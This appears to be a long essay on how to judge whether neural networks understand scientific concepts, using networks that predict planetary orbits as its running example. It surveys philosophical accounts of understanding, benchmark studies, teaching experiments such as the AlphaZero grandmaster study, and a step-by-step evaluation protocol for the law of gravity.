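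Suppose a planet on a circular orbit at 1 AU suddenly speeds up by 10%. It moves onto an ellipse that reaches 1.53 AU. The Newtonian network should predict the new orbit once both of its positions are from after the change. The Keplerian network's 100 positions would still be mostly from the old circle, so an ellipse fitted to all of them would be wrong for some time.

A heavier star could reverse the result. A planet on a circular orbit 1 AU from a star of two solar masses moves at 1.41 times the earth's speed, which at the same distance from the sun would be just fast enough to escape. The Newtonian network has only been given data from one sun, so if it applied its rule consistently, it would predict that the planet leaves. The Keplerian network could predict the rest of the circular orbit, because its context already includes the planet's path and speed.

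These predictions follow from the two methods, and no published study appears to have tested them. If they are right, the Newtonian network has learned how an orbit depends on velocity but not how it depends on the star's mass. The Keplerian network hasn't learned the role of mass either, and it couldn't predict what would happen if the mass doubled.

### Compression

Daniel Wilkenfeld has described understanding as having a representation that one can manipulate to get new answers, and in later work as compression. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, explains compression as having a compact representation from which one can recover the relevant information, rather than a long list of disconnected facts.

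Freeborn uses a standard formula to say when a hypothesis H compresses data D:

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, L(D | H) is the length of what the hypothesis leaves unexplained, and L(D) is the length of the full list of data. Liu and colleagues simulate each orbit as 100 positions, or 200 numbers. Newton's method can regenerate them from four numbers, two for the planet's position and two for its velocity. Kepler's also uses four: the size, elongation and orientation of the ellipse, and the planet's place on it. For a thousand orbits, either method replaces 200,000 numbers with 4,000 and a short rule.

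Newton's and Kepler's methods still compress the data equally well when a second star is added, because each needs one more number. Newton's needs the star's mass, and Kepler's needs a new constant for the third law. Newton's description compresses more only when the data include other phenomena, such as falling apples. Both networks were given only orbits around one sun, so compression gives no reason to rank one network above the other.

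It is harder to credit either network with manipulation, because in a swap experiment the researcher changes the distance and the network only computes the consequences. A person who understands orbits, by contrast, can decide to imagine a different distance.

### Whether understanding has to be true

Newton's law of gravitation is very accurate but strictly false. Mercury's orbit, for example, rotates about 43 arcseconds a century more than the law predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference. If only true theories provided understanding, Newton's would provide none, yet it seems to explain why planets move as they do.

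Catherine Elgin argues that falsehoods can be central to scientific understanding. Hubert and Malfatti discuss her example of the ideal gas law, which treats a gas as if its molecules exerted no forces on one another. No real gas is like this, but the law helps scientists understand how real gases behave. Elgin expects science always to use such idealisations. De Regt and Gijsbers go further and say that even a wildly false theory can give understanding, such as phlogiston theory, which held that burning substances give off an invisible material called phlogiston.

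Hubert and Malfatti reply that a false theory can still be a source of true beliefs. Someone who knows which parts of a model are idealised can believe only the rest. Even phlogiston theory was right that something gets lost in burning, because the burning substance gives up electrons to oxygen. This reply requires the person's beliefs to be true, but not the whole theory. The person must also be able to tell which parts of the theory are true. Only someone who knows modern chemistry can do that for phlogiston theory, so the example doesn't show that chemists at the time understood burning. Hubert and Malfatti accept that extracting the truths is hard without hindsight.

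A network that outputs positions cannot mark part of its calculation as idealised, so its users have to work out which parts are. In the simulations no part is idealised, because the planet obeys Newton's law exactly and moves on an exact ellipse, so both networks' methods are true of their target. Both would be false of the real solar system, and a fixed ellipse would be further from the truth because planets pull on one another. An evaluator who requires truth therefore has to specify the target and the acceptable error.

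### Freeborn's account and fractured understanding

Freeborn's account is deliberately minimal so that it can apply to machines. A system understands a property of a target if four conditions hold:

- Part of the system is an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the target, such as a fixed rule for turning a planet's position into input numbers.
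- The system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

To test for memorisation, Freeborn suggests changing something that should make no difference. For example, rotating a whole orbit by 90 degrees should not change the predicted distances from the sun. A network that predicted well for ellipses pointing one way but badly for ellipses pointing another would have learned a rule with a narrow range.

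Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. Freeborn says that Kepler understood more than Brahe because he could derive the observations from an ellipse, and Newton understood more than Kepler because he could derive the ellipse from a force. Gauss then explained why the force weakens with the square of the distance. Something that spreads evenly in all directions from a point passes through spheres of area 4πr², so at twice the distance it covers four times the area and is a quarter as strong.

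Freeborn also trained two networks on a small set of Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky over time. It captured real patterns, such as Mars's occasional backward motion, but contained no orbit. The other had an ellipse and the equal-areas rule built in and had to find the numbers that describe the orbit. It found an eccentricity of 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093, and a period of 687 days. Freeborn grants that people can debate how much of this understanding comes from learning. The Keplerian transformer is a better case here because nobody built an ellipse into it.

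His broader claim, the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, is that deep networks often have real but fragmented understanding. They rely on many local rules that each work for some inputs, and their internal variables rarely match the natural variables of the subject. A flexible network can fit its data with such a patchwork, and training tends to produce one because it proceeds by small improvements. Once the error is low, further training does little to replace the patchwork with a single principle.

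Fractured understanding would explain why a model can seem brilliant on one problem and hopeless on a similar one. However, Freeborn's examples are mostly successes, and most of the evidence for fracture comes from other research, such as a study that found language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb. Freeborn doesn't estimate how common fractured understanding is.

### Features, facts and circuits

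Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections. They distinguish three levels of understanding in language models, each with its own mechanism. The last column gives a possible counterpart in an orbit network.

| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Mechanism | Counterpart for orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | A feature, or direction in the activations | One direction for distance on every orbit |
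| State of the world | Things and the facts about them | Links between features, updated as facts change | The planet's current position and velocity |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A circuit that carries out the rule | A calculation of the pull from the distance |

Their main example of principled understanding is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 55 and 71, which add up to 126, the answer is 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new ones rose to nearly 100%. It had learned to convert each number to an angle, with 113 steps to a full circle, and to combine the angles with trigonometric formulas. This gives the remainder because moving 126 steps around the circle ends in the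 same place as moving 13.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that this circuit meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding. It brings many facts under one principle, replaces memorised cases, relies on true mathematical identities and works for new inputs. The network switched from memorising to calculating only when training penalised large weights, which fits Freeborn's view that networks need extra pressure to unify what they have learned.

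Both orbit networks could reach the highest level. A circuit that fits ellipses also brings many positions under one rule, so the scheme doesn't rank computing force above fitting ellipses.

Beckmann and Queloz also consider the objection that a model may not understand something just because it can be decoded from the model. A climate model may have no variable for jet streams, yet a classifier could find them in its calculations. Nobody would say that the model understands jet streams, so a probe's ability to read an Othello board from a network should not show that the network understands the board. They reply that linear probes can read the board, that the directions for neighbouring squares lie near each other, and that editing the network's representation of the board changes its moves.

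The reply about editing matters most for gravity, because force could be linearly readable just as a by-product and still be like the jet stream.

A single model can also use several mechanisms at once. The Othello network seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough by then. An evaluator should therefore credit a model with understanding on particular tasks, and check whether it uses the same mechanism on others.

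### How something might work and how it does work

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, warn against treating a correct description of a network's calculation as a description of the world. Researchers usually check that the model's predictions match the phenomenon and that the explanation matches the model, but neither check shows how the phenomenon itself works.

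Oh and Jin imagine two models that give the right output for every input. One works the way the phenomenon does, and the other works differently. Each can have a perfectly faithful explanation, so checking for reliability and faithfulness cannot distinguish them. A scientist who accepts the first model's explanation as true of the phenomenon is therefore right only by luck.

Accurate Keplerian and Newtonian networks would nearly be such a pair. A faithful explanation of the Keplerian network would describe ellipses and leave out gravity. The reasons to believe in a gravitational force come from elsewhere, including the match between the moon's acceleration and a falling apple's.

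Oh and Jin, crediting Emily Sullivan, distinguish how-possibly explanations, which give causes that could produce a phenomenon, from how-actually explanations, which give the causes that do. They argue that a reliable model with a faithful explanation cannot establish how the phenomenon actually works, and that it can suggest a possibility worth investigating only with support from theory or further experiments. In one of their examples, networks detected a respiratory infection in chest X-rays partly from the markers for left and right. The explanations correctly showed this, but the markers had nothing to do with the disease, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

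The same distinction is useful for the network itself. A formula that fits a network's outputs shows how the network might compute them, but interventions are needed to show how it actually does. Newton's law can therefore explain the planets' motion correctly even when the network computes its outputs some other way.

### Consciousness, contact with the world and reasons

Some philosophers think none of this would be enough. On one view, understanding involves conscious experience. Chen and colleagues give the example of learning that the sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the earth and then seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. The comparison seems to add something the number lacks, and a system without experience might miss it.

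There are two replies to the claim that understanding requires conscious experience. First, the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to actual understanding, since people often have one without the other. Second, experience may be a way to acquire a good internal model without being part of the resulting understanding. Neither reply proves that consciousness is irrelevant, but the requirement is hard to use in an evaluation because researchers have no accepted way to measure experience. It also wouldn't distinguish the two networks, because none of the evidence about them concerns experience.

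On another view, understanding something requires the right kind of contact with it. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. A different person might have produced the same internal state in the therapist, but it still seems wrong to say that the therapist understands that person, whom it has never dealt with. Critics of language models argue that words alone don't provide this contact, and that a system needs senses or an intention to communicate. Defenders answer that the models are connected to the world through the people who wrote their training texts.

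For the orbit networks, the answer depends on whether the target is simulated planets or real ones. Both networks learned from simulations, so they have direct contact with simulated planets and only an indirect link to real ones, through the people who put Newton's law into the simulator. The network of Lemos and colleagues learned from NASA's data on the solar system, so it is more plausibly about actual planets.

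The system must also have reasons for accepting its explanation. For Hubert and Malfatti, ideal understanding requires reasonable grounds for endorsing a theory and a fit between the theory and the person's other beliefs. Neither network compares an explanation based on ellipses with one based on forces. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that a penalty on large weights plays a similar role because it favours simple solutions, but the penalty is part of the training procedure and does not give the finished network a reason it could use.

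Hubert and Malfatti's conditions describe the best possible understanding, so a system can fail to meet them and still understand something. Ordinary standards are lower and vary with the setting. Wei points out that a child who says the sun's gravity keeps the earth going around it may count as understanding the orbit by classroom standards but not by those of a university seminar.

### Where the verdicts differ

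If the two networks work as Liu and colleagues believe, the accounts give these results:

| Account | Keplerian network | Newtonian network |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on ordinary orbits | Better over long stretches | Worse over long stretches |
| De Regt: seeing consequences without calculating | Cannot take the test | Cannot take the test |
| Woodward: what would change | Probably fails after a sudden change of speed | Copes with the change of speed, fails with a heavier star |
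| Wilkenfeld: compression | Four numbers per orbit | Four numbers per orbit |
| Freeborn: model, links and prediction | Understands orbits to some degree | Understands orbits to some degree, perhaps more deeply |
| Beckmann and Queloz: a circuit for a principle | Possible | Possible |
| Explicit reasons | Fails | Fails |

An evaluator who cares only about ordinary predictions should prefer the Keplerian network, while one who cares about changes of speed should prefer the Newtonian network. The second evaluator would also need more varied training data before concluding that either network has learned the effect of a star's mass.

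Chen and colleagues mention a standard of depth, with roots in the work of Philip Kitcher, on which a model with Newton's laws is deeper because Kepler's laws follow from them. But for one planet and one sun, Shi's proofs show that Newton's laws also follow from Kepler's. Newton's theory is deeper because it also covers apples, moons and other stars. The Newtonian network has learned none of that, so the fact that Newton understood more than Kepler does not show that the network understands more.

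### Whether the explanation belongs to the model

Neither orbit network could state Newton's law, even if it used the law at every step. That inability alone is a weak reason to deny that a network understands. Freeborn points out that a physicist can catch a ball without calculating its path or being able to say how the brain predicts it. A honeybee colony can combine the directions given by many dancing bees, although no bee could do the trigonometry. He counts such cases as tacit understanding.

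Whether the network uses the decoded law matters more than whether the law can be derived from its outputs. The law describes something the network does if changing the network's internal representation of force changes its predictions as Newtonian mechanics requires. If a physicist derives the law from the outputs of the Keplerian network, the explanation is the physicist's. The formula that Lemos and colleagues extracted is an intermediate case, because part of its accuracy came from the formula search and the refitted masses, not from the network.

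For Freeborn, a system's abilities depend on what it runs in normal operation. A probe that an investigator trains afterwards provides evidence about the network, but it doesn't give the network the ability to work out a force. If engineers built the probe into the system, so that it reported a force with every prediction, the enlarged system could have that ability.

He seems more generous about Othello, where he says the network understands the board even though it outputs only moves and researchers need a probe to see the board. The best way to reconcile the two verdicts is to say that the network uses the board to choose its moves, and that this internal use is enough for understanding. The Newtonian network would then understand something about force without ever reporting a force.

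Another response is to count the people as part of the system that understands. In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a person who doesn't know Chinese answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook. A common reply is that the person and the rulebook together understand Chinese. Chen and colleagues likewise allow that a model and its user might understand something as a unit. A network, a formula search and a physicist could together understand gravity in this sense, but we would learn little about the network from this, since the physicist could understand gravity without it.

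## Comparing what a model explains with what it can do

Evaluators can also judge a model by its answers, as teachers judge students, and set aside disputes about its inner workings. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) defend this approach in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*. Their co-author De Regt ties understanding to skill in using a theory. The group treats understanding as an ability that comes in degrees and sees no reason to require a particular mechanism behind it.

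### Three levels of question

Barman and colleagues measure understanding with what-questions, why-questions and what-if questions. For gravity, these could be:

| Level | Ability tested | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Recalling information | How does the sun's pull change with distance? | It falls with the square of the distance |
| Why | Building an explanation | Why does Mars have a longer year than the earth? | Its path is longer, and the weaker pull there keeps only a slower planet on its orbit |
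| What if | Working out what would happen if things were different | If the pull fell with the cube of the distance and the earth's year stayed the same, how long would a planet at 2 AU take? | Four years |

For a circular orbit under the inverse-cube law, k/r³ = v²/r, where k is a constant. The speed v is then proportional to 1/r and the period to r², so doubling the distance makes the year four times as long. A model that had only memorized Kepler's third law would answer 2.83 years.

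What-if questions can change a quantity in the system, such as the stiffness of a spring, or introduce an outside event, such as the spring breaking. In a question about gravity, the event could be the sun suddenly losing 60% of its mass. The earth would escape, because a planet on a circular orbit moves fast enough to escape if the sun suddenly loses at least half its mass.

A system's score depends on how many questions it answers correctly, with some counting more than others. Barman and colleagues keep the easier levels because a system that can explain why something happens, but not what would change it, may still have some understanding. They leave the questions and thresholds to experts in each field and report no scores.

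A language model's training data contains many explanations of why planets move as they do, so the model may answer questions at the first two levels from memory. One recommendation is to use questions whose answers are hard to find online. An evaluator can also check whether a model that explains a concept correctly can apply it.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that short exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

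"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), with f\* as the correct interpretation. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions such that if a human interpretation agrees with f\* on those questions, it agrees with f\* everywhere.

Suppose people held only three beliefs about the sun's pull: that it is the same at every distance, that it falls as 1/r, or that it falls as 1/r². Asking how the pull at 2 AU compares with the pull at 1 AU would then be a keystone set, because each belief gives a different answer (1, ½ or ¼). But a model might answer ¼ for 2 AU and ½ for 3 AU, which fits none of the three beliefs. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, where a model passes a test that no person who misunderstood the concept could pass, but still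 gets the concept wrong.

The main experiment in "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" used definitions as the initial test of understanding. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to decide whether examples fitted a concept, write their own examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but failed to produce the rhymes, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

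The table covers only concepts that the model had defined correctly.

| Task | Published failure rate | Wrong answers, all models | Best and worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 28% | 24% and 33% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% | 23% and 62% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% | 29% and 52% |

The first row differs because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification so that guessing would score 1. Critics fairly object that this makes the failures look more common than they were, but 28% is still a high error rate on concepts the models had just defined.

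A more serious weakness is that no people took the same tests. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not show that a person understands the concept either. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this by also requiring a model to classify several examples correctly before crediting it with the concept. Models that passed did only modestly better on ten further questions. The longer test was therefore still a poor guide to what models can do, and without human results we can't tell whether it would be a good guide for people.

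Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to judge whether it was an example. Without the doubling used in the paper's scores, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time overall, ranging from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that models hold conflicting representations of the same concept. But they examined only outputs, and a model with a single, correct representation could also contradict itself by making a mistake while writing.

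All of these models now have much stronger successors, so the rates may be a poor guide to current models. Also, none of the concepts came from physics.

Models can also succeed at a task without correctly explaining why. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models choose settings for two technical tasks and explain their choices. In the first task, making compiled programs run better, the success rate of the choices was 31 percentage points higher than the rate at which explanations identified the right cause. The gap reversed when the models tuned the training of a machine-learning model, with explanations right more often than choices worked, by 30 points. Chacón Sartori attributes the reversal to how much of the relevant cause the model could observe. That explanation is tentative because there were only two tasks, and they differ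 in many other ways. The results do show that evaluators have to measure explanation and action separately.

### What right answers can still show

On well-defined problems in physics, the best models now make few mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the experts' solutions.

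These results show that such models can do advanced physics calculations, but they are less informative about how. Without web search, Astra still solved 46 problems. Many of these need detailed formulas from the literature, and Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorised much of that literature. But the problems were new, so a memorised formula was often only a starting point.

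One problem, for example, adapted a published calculation about a black string, an elongated relative of a black hole, from five dimensions to four. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the published formulas and used them without changing the number of dimensions. Altering a known problem can show whether a model is able to use what it recalls, as the inverse-cube question does for gravity.

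The models could also write and run programs, even without web access. If a model answers a question about orbits by writing a simulation, the program does part of the calculation, and probing the model's activations won't reveal that part. In that case, a correct answer is evidence about the model and its tools together. An evaluator who wants to know what the network itself computes should repeat the questions without tools.

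Astra failed only one problem, which required finding a differential equation that would produce a given curve. This reverses the direction of most physics calculations and is similar to getting from Kepler's ellipse to Newton's force. No model solved it, but the solution depended partly on a loose reading of the question, so these failures are weak evidence of a general difficulty in inferring laws.

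Scores this close to perfect also can't rank the best models. Astra scored 49 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46, each in a single run. The test still separates weaker models, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 27, and GLM 5.3, which scored 21.

Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, so a model could score full marks with a poor explanation or none. They also point out that physicists have to build theories and choose questions before they can calculate anything. In their experience, current models are worse at this and tend to propose problems that physicists find uninteresting, but Chandra and colleagues did not measure this.

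### Teaching as a test

Another way to judge an explanation is to see whether it helps someone else. In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie defined three grades of machine learning:

- **Weak:** the system's predictions improve with more data.
- **Strong:** the system also expresses what it has learned in symbols.
- **Ultra-strong:** the system also teaches what it has learned to people, who then do better than people who studied only the data.

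A network that learns to predict orbits meets the weak criterion. When Lemos and colleagues added a formula search that returned Newton's law, the combined system met the strong one. The ultra-strong criterion requires an experiment with people, whose result is

effect of the explanation = average score with the explanation − average score with examples alone.

If people who study a list of orbits answer 40% of questions about new stars correctly, and people who receive a decoded law answer 70%, the effect is 30 percentage points.

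In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) ran what they describe as the first test of Michie's highest grade. They had a program that searches for logical rules to account for a set of examples learn the relation "grandparent". They disguised the relation as a fact about invented chemicals so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about families. Participants failed to work out the rule from examples but could apply it to new cases once they were given the program's version.

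In a separate experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students rules for family relations under various names and asked seven questions about each. Students who correctly named the relation "ancestor" got 5.75 questions right on average, compared with 3.08 for those who named it incorrectly. Recognising a familiar idea may have helped students use the rule, or stronger students may have been better at both naming the relation and answering the questions.

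The participants who received the chemistry rule had in effect been told the answer, so their success shows that the rule was correct and usable. The rule was also everything the program had learned, so it was a faithful explanation by design. An explanation of a neural network can be useful without being faithful. A sentence stating Newton's law would help people predict orbits even if the network it supposedly described only fitted ellipses. The teaching test therefore measures how useful an explanation is to the learner, and an evaluator has to check separately whether it describes the model.

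A correct explanation can also fail to help. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) found that people learning simple two-player games did worse with some machine-made explanations than without them. Explanations helped only within a "cognitive window", which depends on how complex the explanation is compared with the task. A learner's failure is therefore weak evidence that the teacher doesn't understand.

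Asking another model to rate explanations doesn't solve this problem. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used language models to write explanations of how to find a fault in an electrical circuit. The best strategy is to choose the test that comes closest to ruling out half of the possible faults. Three language models, two of which had written some of the explanations, rated the model-written explanations above handmade ones from earlier teaching experiments. But people who read the model-written explanations did no better than people who taught themselves, either on circuits or on two related tasks. Short explanations by experts did help participants who had started with higher scores. The results are exploratory, according to Ai and colleagues, but they are a good reason to test explanations on learners.

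Barman and colleagues discuss a different teaching test, which Krenn and colleagues proposed in 2022. A machine explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions both. The machine counts as understanding the theory if the referee can't tell whose explanations are better. Barman and colleagues object that both could be equally wrong, and that a good teacher could fail because of a poor student. They would instead test the student before and after the lesson, with different questions on the same material, and test the teacher separately.

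### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

The most ambitious teaching experiment used knowledge that no person had put into words. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero's activations and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

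They treated a concept as a direction v in AlphaZero's activations. To find one, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with sequences it had considered and rejected, and looked for a v with as few nonzero numbers as possible such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ is the activation for a position in the preferred sequence, z⁻ is the activation for the corresponding position in a rejected one, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. This finds concepts that increase along AlphaZero's chosen plan. Reversing the inequality finds ones that the plan keeps low, such as a danger it avoids.

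Schut and colleagues then filtered the candidates. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if that version improved on other positions of the same kind, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could account for them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

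Each grandmaster first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new ones based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
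| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, a net gain of 11 puzzles. The published standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with that total imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the concepts. The evidence for an improvement is therefore weaker than it appears.

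It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. When Schut and colleagues taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they also tried training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters. Seeing any of AlphaZero's surprising moves might have encouraged the grandmasters to look for unusual ideas. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for players who routinely search for such moves. The study also included no grandmasters who practised without seeing the solutions. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, but with four per concept in each round, one set could easily have been harder.

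A study could separate the two effects by teaching each grandmaster some concepts with matching positions and others with random AlphaZero positions. If the grandmasters improved more on the concepts taught with matching positions, they would have learned something specific to those concepts.

The grandmasters never received a verbal explanation. Schut and colleagues describe some of the concepts in their paper but caution that the descriptions may be incomplete. The experiment suggests that people may be able to learn a concept from examples before anyone can state it, so the lack of a verbal explanation is weak evidence that there is nothing to learn from a model.

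### Adding decoding to the comparison

Behavioural tests show the text a model produces about gravity and the accuracy of its predictions. Decoding adds evidence about what the model computes. In the table below, "law in use" means that probes have found the quantities in Newton's law inside the network and that changing them changes the model's predictions as the law requires. Text from a decoder isn't enough for this label, because a decoder that is itself a language model can produce the law from what it learned in its own training.

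| States the law | Predicts new cases | Law in use | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The model uses another method, or decoding missed the law |
| Yes | No | Yes | Some questions don't trigger the calculation, or a later step goes wrong |
| Yes | No | No | The model repeats the law without being able to apply it |
| No | Yes | Yes | The model uses the law but can't report it |
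| No | Yes | No | The model uses another method, or decoding missed the law |
| No | No | Yes | The law works only for the cases used in decoding, or the decoding method supplied it |

When a model predicts well but decoding fails, an evaluator should look for other ways it might represent the problem. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They decoded human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. The deeper layers may use concepts that people don't have, or the same concepts in a form the method missed. For gravity, an evaluator could ask about a heavier star, because a model that only applies Kepler's laws would answer incorrectly.

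If a model states the law but gets predictions wrong, decoding can help separate failures that look the same in the outputs. The evaluator could repeat the internal edits on the questions the model gets wrong. If the network calculates the right force there too, the mistake comes later, perhaps in the arithmetic. If the force appears only on questions the model gets right, the model can calculate it but doesn't always do so. If the force appears on neither set of questions, the model may only be repeating a sentence from its training data. Mancoridis and colleagues couldn't make these distinctions from outputs alone.

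In the last row, the evaluator should suspect the decoding first. A flexible probe may itself have calculated the force, or a flexible mapping may have made the edits work. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would help reveal either problem.

Even when all three kinds of evidence agree, the explanation may have nothing to do with the prediction. A language model could calculate an orbit with one part of its network and recite Newton's law with another. Chacón Sartori argues that understanding also requires the explanation and the action to be properly connected. An evaluator could test this by changing the network's internal value for the planet's distance from 1 AU to 2 AU, then asking the model how strong the gravitational pull is and why. If the calculated pull fell to a quarter and the model explained that the planet was twice as far away, both answers would probably depend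 on the same internal value. If the pull changed but the explanation still put the planet at 1 AU, the model might have produced the two answers separately. It might also have reread the original distance in the prompt, so the evaluator would have to change the distance everywhere the model could retrieve it.

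## An evaluation of one concept, worked through for gravity

Probes, interventions, new tasks and direct questions each rule out only some of the ways a network could succeed without using the law of gravity. An evaluator can combine them in seven steps:

1. Write the concept down as quantities and the dependencies between them.
2. Name the rival explanations of the network's success.
3. Choose decoders, baselines and pass marks before looking at any results.
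4. Decode the quantities.
5. Change them inside the network.
6. Test the network under changed conditions.
7. Compare the results with what the model says and does.

The aim is construct validity, a term from psychology for how far a test score is evidence about what the tester wants to measure. AI benchmarks often fall short of it. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

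### The concept and its rivals

Gravity has an agreed definition, so step 1 is easy:

| Change | Planet's acceleration | Force on the planet |
|---|---|---|
| Double the distance | Falls to a quarter | Falls to a quarter |
| Double the star's mass | Doubles | Doubles |
| Double the planet's mass | Stays the same | Doubles |
| Add another body | Its pull adds to the star's, allowing for direction | The same |

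The list should include changes that make no difference. If a probe's reading of acceleration rises with the planet's mass, it is measuring something else, probably force.

The evaluation should also separate the quantities in the network's input from those it would have to work out. Kantamneni and colleagues call a quantity an intermediate if the network uses it but neither receives it nor outputs it. In a network that predicts orbits, the planet's position is an input, while the star's mass and gravitational pull would be intermediates. A correct answer doesn't show which intermediate a network computed. Suppose y = wx, and a network must predict y₂ from x₁, y₁ and x₂. It can work out w = y₁/x₁ and multiply by x₂, or work out x₂/x₁ and multiply by y₁. Both methods give the correct answer, but the second never computes w.

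An evaluator therefore needs a list of rivals. For gravity, it should include at least these:

- The network fits an ellipse to past positions.
- It finds the most similar orbit in its training data and copies the next step.
- It continues the curve by assuming that the acceleration stays the same. With three past positions, its prediction is 3 × the current position − 3 × the previous one + the one before that. On a circular orbit at 1 AU, with the time step of 0.2 that Liu and colleagues used, this misses by only 0.008 AU and ignores the sun completely.
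- The pull is readable only as a by-product of accurate positions.
- The decoder, not the network, computes the pull.
- A language model repeats the law from its training text.

These two steps succeed if two evaluators with the same results would agree on which explanations fit those results. The steps don't rule out any rival explanation by themselves. If no planned test distinguishes the concept from a rival, even perfect scores won't rule out that rival.

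### Pass marks

An evaluator who sets the pass mark after seeing the scores can usually find one that the network meets. Trying many probes also makes a pass easier to get. If 20 useless probes each have an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Liu and colleagues probed for more than 20 quantities and reported the best layer for each. Luck is unlikely to explain a score of 0.999, but it could matter in closer cases. An evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing the layer on one set of orbits and scoring it on another.

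For gravity, reasonable pass marks might be:

- On stars with masses outside the probe's training data, a linear probe's average error in the pull is below 10%. It is also less than half the error of the same probe on the raw positions or on an untrained network.
- When the evaluator swaps distances inside the network, the pull varies as distance to a power between −2.1 and −1.9. When the evaluator swaps the star's mass, the power is between 0.9 and 1.1.
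- Under changed conditions, at least 95% of predicted paths lie closer to Newton's prediction than to any rival's.

The power is the logarithm of the ratio of the accelerations divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the distances. If swapping 1 AU for 2 AU cuts the acceleration from 1 to 0.26, the power is log 0.26 / log 2, or −1.94, which passes. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but without any thresholds, a later pass may be due to luck or a lenient evaluator, and without the baselines it may be due to the decoder.

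### Running the tests

The remaining steps produce evidence about the network:

| Test | What a pass means | What a fail means | Rivals that a pass counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Decode the pull around stars of new masses | The network makes the pull easier to read than its inputs do | The pull is absent, or has a form the probe misses | The decoder does the work |
| 5. Swap the distance, then the star's mass | The network uses these values as the law requires | It doesn't use them, or the edit missed another copy | By-product, ellipse fitting |
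| 6a. Change the star's mass during an orbit | The network's rule includes the star's mass | It ignores the mass or relies on old positions | Ellipse fitting, memorised orbits |
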